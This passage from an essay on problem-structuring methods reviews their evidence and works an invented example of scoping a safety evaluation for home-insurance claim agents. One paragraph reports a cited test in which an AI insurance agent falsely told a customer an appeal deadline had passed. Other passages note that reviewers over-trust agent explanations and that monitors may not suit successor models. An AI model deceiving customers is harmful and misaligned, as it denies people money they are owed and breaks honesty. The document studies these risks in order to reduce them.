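Midgley and two colleagues saw this pattern while helping a large food company in Nigeria reduce waste. Such projects usually involve only the company and its suppliers, but the researchers also spoke to local community leaders, who said the company was dumping animal waste, including carcasses, near people's homes. Managers knew about the problem and faced rising fines, but they didn't know what else to do, since they had already moved the dump once.

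The researchers brought the two sides together in workshops. An official they interviewed suggested generating electricity from the waste, which would also help with power cuts that killed whole batches of eggs and chicks. The company needed to double its chicken production to have enough waste, so it checked that it could sell the extra chickens and then approved the investment.

Midgley calls the outcome a win for everyone concerned, including local people who got more work. The community had already complained to inspectors about the dumping, and the boundary critique brought it into a project that would otherwise have ignored it. The new boundary had a margin too, since the solution required twice as many chickens and Midgley's account doesn't mention their welfare. The method is strongest when people are already complaining and those in charge have learned to discount them. It is of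 little use for harms nobody has noticed, and someone has to speak for those who can't complain.

### Choosing a method

In the early 1990s, Flood and Jackson proposed a scheme for matching methods to situations, which Tsoukas (1993) reproduces in *The Road to Emancipation Is Through Organizational Development*. The scheme recommends assumption surfacing for simple problems on which people disagree, soft systems methodology for complex ones, and Ulrich's questions for simple problems where some people can coerce others. It has only a question mark for complex problems with coercion.

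Tsoukas objected that Flood and Jackson sometimes classified the assumptions behind methods and sometimes the situations themselves, which are different tasks. In practice, a group must also know how complex its problem is and whether anyone is under pressure before it can find the right row, and it might only learn this by using a method. For this reason, Ulrich argued that people should examine boundaries in any situation that might hide a conflict. The school could ask the twelve questions first, which takes little preparation, and use the answers to choose another method.

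### How well the methods work

The evidence that problem-structuring methods work is weak. In *Towards a new framework for evaluating systemic problem structuring methods*, Midgley, Cavana and colleagues (2013) found that most claims of success rest on single cases and the researchers' own reflections. These researchers are often experienced, but they may miss effects they weren't looking for, and they seldom publish failures.

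Group model building, a related method in which a group diagrams a system's feedback loops, has the most evidence. Rouwette and Franco report that 88 of 107 early projects collected evaluation data, but these were mostly observations that informed the researchers' own reflections. For SODA, a survey found 200 published applications from 1989 to 2018, but only 19 included workshops, and the survey didn't report their effects. Rouwette and Franco searched for studies from 2000 to 2020 and found just 12 that checked whether a method had delivered what its supporters claimed. All but one concerned group model building. The exception concerned decision conferencing, in which a group scores options against agreed criteria, so none of the 12 evaluated the methods described above.

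These studies measured success mainly by whether people communicated better, learned something, reached agreement, felt committed to the result and carried it out. Researchers often rely on questionnaires after a workshop. Midgley and colleagues' questionnaire has 14 questions about what the workshop achieved and 13 about what may have gone wrong, each answered on a five-point scale. They acknowledge that it can't capture later effects.

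Studies of group model building in real organisations mostly found improvements on these measures, but researchers have struggled to reproduce them in controlled settings. People are also poor judges of how much a workshop has changed them. In a study of 26 decision conferences, participants felt that about 70% had produced important decisions, but their openness to change predicted success better than any feature of the method did. Some of the success may therefore be due to the groups' willingness to change rather than to the method.

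Better comparisons are difficult. Students in a laboratory don't have to live with their decision, so they may not argue as people do when their jobs are at stake. In the field, researchers rarely find two groups with the same problem, and some consider it unethical to withhold help from one of them. In the largest comparison that Midgley and colleagues cite, which covered 239 cases of public participation, intensive processes such as mediation achieved more than public meetings. This is mildly encouraging, since problem-structuring workshops are intensive too, but the study didn't examine them separately. Lami and Tavella, in *On the usefulness of soft OR models in decision making*, note that researchers still disagree about how to find out whether the methods are "better than doing nothing".

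Rouwette and Franco, who have more than 20 years of research and consulting experience in this field, give "a careful 'yes'" when they ask whether the approaches in their book are evidence-based. That answer seems fair for the claim that a trained facilitator can help a team communicate and agree. But we learn little from it about Type III errors, because a group that agreed on the wrong problem could score well on all of these measures.

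Researchers could test a method directly by giving groups the documents from a past project, without revealing how it failed, and recording how many groups include the cause of the failure in their definition of the problem. Suppose 30% of groups would include it after an ordinary discussion and 50% after using the method. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 90 groups of each kind, or 180 workshops to test one method on one case. Smaller trials could detect only very large benefits.

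### Facilitators, power and agreement

Critics argue that good results may come from a skilled facilitator rather than from the method. The available studies can't rule this out, because they seldom compare different facilitators using the same method on similar problems. Supporters can reply that surgery also depends on skill, but surgical technique still matters. Rouwette and Franco add that research on group decisions supports much of what facilitators do. In a study of 400 organisational decisions, those that managers made with the people affected were faster to make, more often carried out and more successful than those imposed from above. This is a correlation, however, and could arise because managers consult people more when a decision is easy.

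The reply about skill is reasonable, but it means that a company can't expect the same results just from downloading a list of questions. The school's written list of assumptions offers some protection if the facilitator steered the discussion, because anyone who reads it can see which assumptions the group considered uncertain and challenge them.

Unequal power is a more serious problem. A junior teacher might not contradict the head in front of colleagues, and whoever pays for the workshop usually decides who attends. Midgley reports the criticism that projects within a single organisation can give people an impression of radical change while leaving wider inequalities unchanged. Facilitators can collect comments anonymously or meet less powerful people separately. When Midgley and two colleagues helped design services for children under 16 who were living on the streets, they interviewed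 young people individually and used photographs and picture cards in some interviews to prompt ideas.

These measures help people speak but can't make anyone act on what they hear. The Nigerian company had a financial reason to listen because inspectors could fine it. An AI company that invites critics to a workshop and then ignores them loses very little, unless a regulator, a contract or public pressure gives it a reason to act on the results.

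Groups may also mistake agreement for correctness, even though few of these methods aim for simple consensus. Soft systems methodology seeks arrangements that people can accept while they disagree, and assumption surfacing sets groups against each other. Midgley and colleagues say that a common understanding can be an agreed account of people's differences. But evaluators count consensus as a success, and tired groups have good reason to want it. A group can reduce this risk by recording objections along with its chosen definition and comparing that definition with real incidents, including some from other organisations.

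### Uses on AI

Rouwette and Franco sorted 50 applications of facilitated modelling from 2010 to 2020 by field. Their categories include health, government, mining and information technology, but AI isn't a category of its own. There is little direct evidence of how these methods perform on AI safety problems.

A related project at Google Research does try to change how AI developers formulate problems. Sethi, Martin and Klu (2025) argue in *SYMBIOSIS* that developers often know too little about the communities their systems will affect, and so make wrong assumptions about what causes a problem. Community members may understand the causes well but be unable to read or build the diagrams that specialists use. The project's platform collects published models of social problems and includes an AI assistant that can turn a description in ordinary language into a causal diagram, or answer questions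 about an existing diagram in the same language.

Sethi and colleagues used a Gemini model to extract variables, causal links and loops from pictures of diagrams. They trained another model to label research papers by the United Nations' development goals. About 86% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it assigned 67% of the labels it should have. These figures measure how well the platform sorts papers, not whether it helps developers define problems better.

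SYMBIOSIS is based on system dynamics, which models feedback and delays, and doesn't use any of the methods described above. Like SODA, it involves drawing causal maps, but SODA maps come from interviews with the people involved. Sethi and colleagues describe the project as a first stage, in which AI makes systems thinking easier to use. They leave most of the work on using systems thinking to improve AI itself to later research.

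An AI assistant could make these methods much faster to use. It could draft ten root definitions for the school in a minute, or argue against an assumption that all the participants shared. But it could account for pupils hiding disturbing answers only if someone had told it about this, and an assistant built on the same model as the tutor might overlook the same things.

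## A worked example: checking the scope of a safety evaluation

An invented home insurer runs twenty AI agents that talk to customers, decide claims and pay them from a shared weekly budget. The insurer calls the agents safe if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of their replies is harmful, meaning insulting, discriminatory or dangerous to follow. Testers sent 3,000 single prompts and found no harmful reply. All figures about the insurer, including those in the tables, are also invented.

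The case is close to current practice. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven AI agents in Australia that handle claims for food spoiled during power cuts, although a person still makes each payment decision.

The invented insurer gives its agents more freedom. They decide 100,000 claims a year and write roughly ten replies on each. Staff must approve the 10,000 payments above $1,000, but the agents make the rest alone. A separate fraud filter refuses another 4,000 claims a year before any agent sees them.

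### What the clean result supports

After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful replies, with 95% confidence. This only just meets the insurer's definition. The agents write a million replies a year, so even at that rate they would write 1,000 harmful ones.

The limit also applies only to replies like those tested. Each test was an opening message, and only one reply in ten answers one. The result therefore gives almost no evidence about the other 900,000 replies, including those in the 5,000 conversations a year that run past 40 messages.

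An agent can lose track of a long conversation without writing anything harmful. *CARE* (2026), which examines customer-service agents, describes a customer who had paid for an order that the merchant never confirmed. The customer named the right merchant, but the agent looked up an order from a different one, and the conversation ended in a transfer to a human agent before anyone had checked the right order. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment at Alibaba, notes another difficulty: customers change their minds during a chat. At the insurer, someone with claims for a burst pipe and a stolen bicycle might ask about the pipe and get a polite decision about the bicycle. Drift in long conversations is therefore the first addition to the insurer's list of failures.

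### Three views of the same agents

To look for other omissions, the insurer brings together the head of its AI team, a claims handler, the heads of fraud and finance, a former regulator and two customers, one of whom the filter had refused. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends using several techniques because each has a different focus, and the group follows this advice.

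The group starts by writing three root definitions for the agents:

- Insurer: a system to settle small claims cheaply without upsetting customers.
- Claimant: a system to get people the money their policy owes them while they still need it.
- Regulator: a system to treat similar claims alike and let people challenge a refusal.

The claimant's definition requires someone to check that each payment is correct. Nobody at the insurer checks payments below $1,000, and the safety test would pass an agent that was polite but paid claimants half of what they were owed. The group therefore adds wrong payments to the list.

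The claims agent proposed in *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) shows why the claimant's view matters. It minimises expected payouts plus a penalty for delay, but must pay at least the contractual minimum and at most the policy limit. Without the minimum, it could achieve the lowest total by quickly deciding to pay nothing.

Wrong payments are also likely. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 car, property and health insurance cases. The models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. On a sample of the cases, four human experts averaged about 97% on the decision and 96% on the amount. One model judged 95% of the individual rules correctly, but no model got every rule right in more than 37% of cases. Many cases differed from another case by a single altered fact, which may make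 them harder than ordinary claims. The insurer estimates that 3% of its agents' decisions are wrong, which may well be optimistic.

### What is and what ought to be

The group then takes four of Ulrich's boundary questions and answers each one twice.

| Question | Is | Ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | The insurer and the customers it pays | Everyone with a valid claim |
| What counts as an improvement? | Fewer harmful replies | More people get the right amount on time |
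| What guarantees success? | A clean test, and staff who approve large payments | Evidence that the staff still catch mistakes |
| How can people challenge a decision? | By replying to the agent | By reaching a person, even if no agent ever wrote to them |

The third and last addition to the list is customers whose claims the filter rejects. They never talk to an agent, so no test of replies can include them. Allianz reduces the risk of wrongly rejecting claims in its Australian system by sending possible rejections to experienced claims handlers.

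Giving people someone to talk to isn't enough if they get false information. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 acted as an insurance agent. In a version that gave it instructions to follow, it falsely told a customer that the deadline to appeal a refused MRI scan had passed.

The question about guarantees adds another possible failure. If the agents are usually right, the staff who approve large payments may start to click "approve" without looking. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that people get used to frequent requests for confirmation. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) add in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that even a careful reviewer tends to confirm an agent's explanation instead of judging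 the work independently. They analysed a coding agent inside an AI company, but their finding could also apply to the insurer, whose staff read the agent's reasons before they approve a payment.

Boundary questions have exposed a false guarantee in at least one real project. In *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice*, Duboc, McCord and colleagues (2019) used them on a plan to monitor frail elderly people at home through microphones. The team had assumed that fewer distressed calls to caretakers would indicate success. After interviewing a social worker and a psychologist, it concluded that the number of calls did not guarantee success. The team also realised that the system could reduce people's independence, the opposite of its purpose. Much of this insight came from outsiders, so the insurer would probably learn less if only its own staff answered the questions.

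### When a payment is unsafe

Next the group uses STPA to examine one command, "pay this claim". It can be unsafe in five ways:

- The agent pays when it should not, for example twice for the same damage.
- The agent does not pay a valid claim.
- The agent pays too early, before staff have approved a large amount.
- The agent pays too late, when a family has already had to borrow money for a hotel.
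- The agent stops too soon, for example by ending rent payments while a damaged home is still uninhabitable.

Carlucci and colleagues found a similar timing problem, in which the order to shut down an agent can come after the agent has done harm.

The group looks at the shared budget to find out what could make a payment late. In an ordinary week, the agents pay about 2,000 claims worth $940,000, within their $1.5 million budget. A severe storm could double the claims to $1.88 million. The budget would then be $380,000 short, and about 800 claims would have to wait.

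Each agent checks only whether the budget can cover the claim it is handling. On Monday the agents pay for spoiled food, and by Friday there is nothing left for a family that needs a hotel. Every payment is correct, so testing the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Standard hazard analysis can miss it too if the diagram shows only one agent. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that their framework does not yet fully address systems with several agents.

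There is some evidence that telling agents the order of priority could help. Paliskara and colleagues also tested agents that had to get four software fixes merged before a deadline, with too little testing capacity for all of them. Teams running Opus 5 achieved 81% of the best possible value, and about 97% when they knew the release manager's order of priority. The insurer could likewise tell its agents which claims to pay first. Its test should also count money left unspent while urgent claims wait, since Ezaki and colleagues found that groups of agents can leave shared capacity unused.

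### What each failure costs

The group now estimates how often each failure happens and what it costs. It counts losses to anyone, not just the insurer, because a wrongly refused claim would appear as a saving in the insurer's accounts. An overpayment counts as a loss even though the customer gains from it.

Inattentive staff let wrong payments through, so the group has to avoid counting the same mistake twice. If 3% of decisions are wrong, the agents make 2,700 mistakes on small claims and 300 on large ones. Staff who catch 80% of the mistakes on large claims let 60 through. If they get careless and catch only 30%, they let 210 through. The group counts 60 of these as wrong payments and attributes the other 150 to inattentive staff.

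| Failure | Expected number a year (invented) | Cost of each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Drift in long conversations | 100 | $300 | $30,000 |
| Wrong payments, small claims | 2,700 | $100 | $270,000 |
| Wrong payments, large claims | 60 | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| Honest claimants refused by the filter | 200 | $1,500 | $300,000 |
| Staff who stop checking | 150 | $1,000 | $150,000 |
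| Budget runs out in a storm | 0.5 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | | | $1,030,000 |

The original definition covers $20,000 of this, or about 2%. If the AI team eliminated harmful replies, the expected loss would still be $1,010,000.

### Include, assign or accept

A list of failures is of little use unless each failure leads to a decision. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) assigns a response to each severity level in advance. The worst failures halt automated processing, critical ones go to a person, marginal ones are sampled periodically, and negligible ones need no human attention. In 220 test runs of an auditing system, these rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 to automatic tracking.

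The insurer needs a similar rule for its scope. Let L be the expected yearly loss from a failure, s the share of that loss which a test and the resulting repairs would remove, and C their yearly price. The work pays for itself if

s × L > C

If repairing a failure would save more than it costs and the AI team can make the repair, the team includes the failure in its safety evaluation. If the repair is worth the cost but someone else controls it, the insurer assigns the failure to a named person with the authority and money to act. If the repair would cost more than it saves, the insurer accepts the failure and records why, along with what would change that decision. It must not accept a failure on cost alone if the failure is unlawful or could ruin someone, because the average loss can be low even when one family's loss is terrible.

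| Failure | Test (invented) | Price of test and repairs | Share of loss removed | Yearly saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | Two handlers each decide 1,000 past claims without seeing the agents' answers | $50,000 | 50% | $165,000 | Include |
| Budget runs out | Simulate 60 storm weeks with all twenty agents | $40,000 | 80% | $160,000 | Include |
| Honest claimants refused | A person re-examines 400 refused claims | $60,000 | 70% | $210,000 | Assign to the head of fraud |
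| Staff who stop checking | Add 20 deliberately wrong payments a month to the approval queue | $30,000 | 60% | $90,000 | Assign to the head of claims |
| Drift in long conversations | Run 500 long test conversations | $25,000 | 60% | $18,000 | Accept |

The group also keeps the original test, which costs $3,000 a year, because without it a bad update could make the replies worse.

The samples are large enough to be informative. If 3% of 1,000 sampled decisions are wrong, the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%. Staff who still catch 80% of mistakes would find 16 of the 20 planted ones in an average month. They would find fewer than 12 in only about 1% of months.

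For the repairs, the insurer can follow Doshi and colleagues, who sort an agent's actions into those that software should block, require, allow, or send to a person for confirmation. The payment software could block any amount above the policy limit, require a reason and a contact with every refusal, allow routine small payments, and ask staff to confirm large ones within the limit. The software would enforce these rules outside the agent, so they wouldn't depend on the agent's compliance.

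The four improvements cost $180,000 and, if the estimates are right, reduce the expected annual loss from $1,030,000 to $405,000, a saving of $625,000. Agents that make half as many mistakes also leave fewer for careless staff to miss, which should lower the remaining loss to $375,000. The check on staff then saves only $45,000 by itself, but that is still more than the $30,000 it costs. Better agents may also make staff less attentive, which is another reason to keep the check.

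### When the decision changes

The decision to accept drift depends on an uncertain estimate. In a small trial with simulated customers, 1% of long conversations went wrong. Real customers are less predictable, so the group doubled the rate to 2%. Reid and colleagues recommend multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor like this, and using a larger factor when the simulation is less realistic.

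Nobody can say that the right factor is two and not three. The full test and repairs pay for themselves when the failure rate r satisfies

0.6 × 5,000 × r × $300 > $25,000

So r must exceed about 2.8%. With a factor of three, the rate is 3%, the saving rises to $27,000, and the decision changes from "accept" to "include".

A mistake this close to the threshold hardly matters. If the true rate is 3%, accepting the failure wastes only $2,000 a year. If it is 10%, the saving would be $90,000 and accepting the failure would waste $65,000. The insurer therefore needs to rule out 10%, but it doesn't need to know whether the rate is 2% or 3%.

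The insurer can do this by having staff read 200 real long conversations, which costs $3,000. They should find about four failures if the true rate is 2%, and about twenty if it is 10%. If the insurer reopens the decision when they find ten or more, it has less than a 1% chance of reopening it at a true rate of 2%, and less than a 1% chance of not reopening it at a true rate of 10%. The readers need to know the claims business, or they may misjudge conversations. *CARE* also describes a conversation that looked like a failure, with an order card from the wrong merchant, but was correct.

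### The scope statement

The group puts its decisions into a statement that fits on half a page. The names are invented too.

> This statement sets the scope of the safety evaluation for home claims agents and is valid for twelve months. The evaluation covers the twenty agents acting together, their weekly budget, the fraud filter and the staff who approve payments over $1,000. The AI team (Mara Lind) tests for harmful replies (at most 1 in 1,000) and wrong decisions (at most 1.5%), and simulates storm weeks, in which no urgent claim may wait more than a day. Tomas Reyes, head of fraud, is responsible for wrongly refused claims, and Ines Okafor, head of claims, is responsible for the attention of approving staff. Both have a budget for this work and report every quarter. The managing director, Jo Brandt, has accepted the risk of drift in long conversations because customers can phone a person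 and the full test costs more than it would save. Staff read 200 long conversations a year. The evaluation excludes attacks by outsiders and the fairness of prices, which have their own reviews, and injury claims, which the agents may not handle. The insurer will reopen this statement if it changes the model, its tools or the types of claim; if staff find ten or more failures in the 200 conversations; if staff catch fewer than 12 of 20 planted mistakes in a month; if the agents spend 90% of a weekly budget; or if anyone reports a harm that this statement does not address.

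A change of model is on the list because it can immediately make existing safeguards out of date. Carlucci and colleagues point out that monitors designed around one model's behaviour may not suit its successor.

### Where the procedure could still fail

The main weakness is that the group can list only the failures that somebody in it imagines. Suppose agents leave notes in claim files, and other agents start to treat those notes as company policy. One agent's generous exception could then spread to thousands of claims. The root definitions, boundary questions and list of unsafe payments might not have prompted anyone in the group to think of this.

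Another group might have thought of it. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly find different hazards, and *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that analysts' perspectives affect how they draw the control structure on which the rest of the analysis depends. The insurer can ask two groups to work separately, then use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many failures both missed. Suppose one group lists 12 failures, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's failures, so it may have found about half of all failures, which would put the total at about 20. Together the groups found 16, leaving about 4 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice obvious failures and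 miss obscure ones.

The choice of method also matters. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two older methods, one that lists how each component can fail and one that works backwards from an accident. Participants were on average 12% more effective with STPA than with the first method and 21% more effective than with the second, but STPA took them over 20 minutes longer. This is evidence that STPA finds more problems than the older methods, though it may still miss some.

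The cost estimates could also be badly wrong. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards, because numbers without operating data would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". The insurer has such data for common mistakes, which it can measure from thousands of past claims, but it has far less evidence for its storm estimate. Still, the storm test and repairs would pay for themselves even if the expected loss were only $50,000, a quarter of the estimate.

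A failure's named owner may also have a reason not to look for it. If the head of fraud earns a bonus for every refused claim, each honest claimant the new test finds will reduce that bonus. The insurer would have to change the bonus or assign the failure to someone else.
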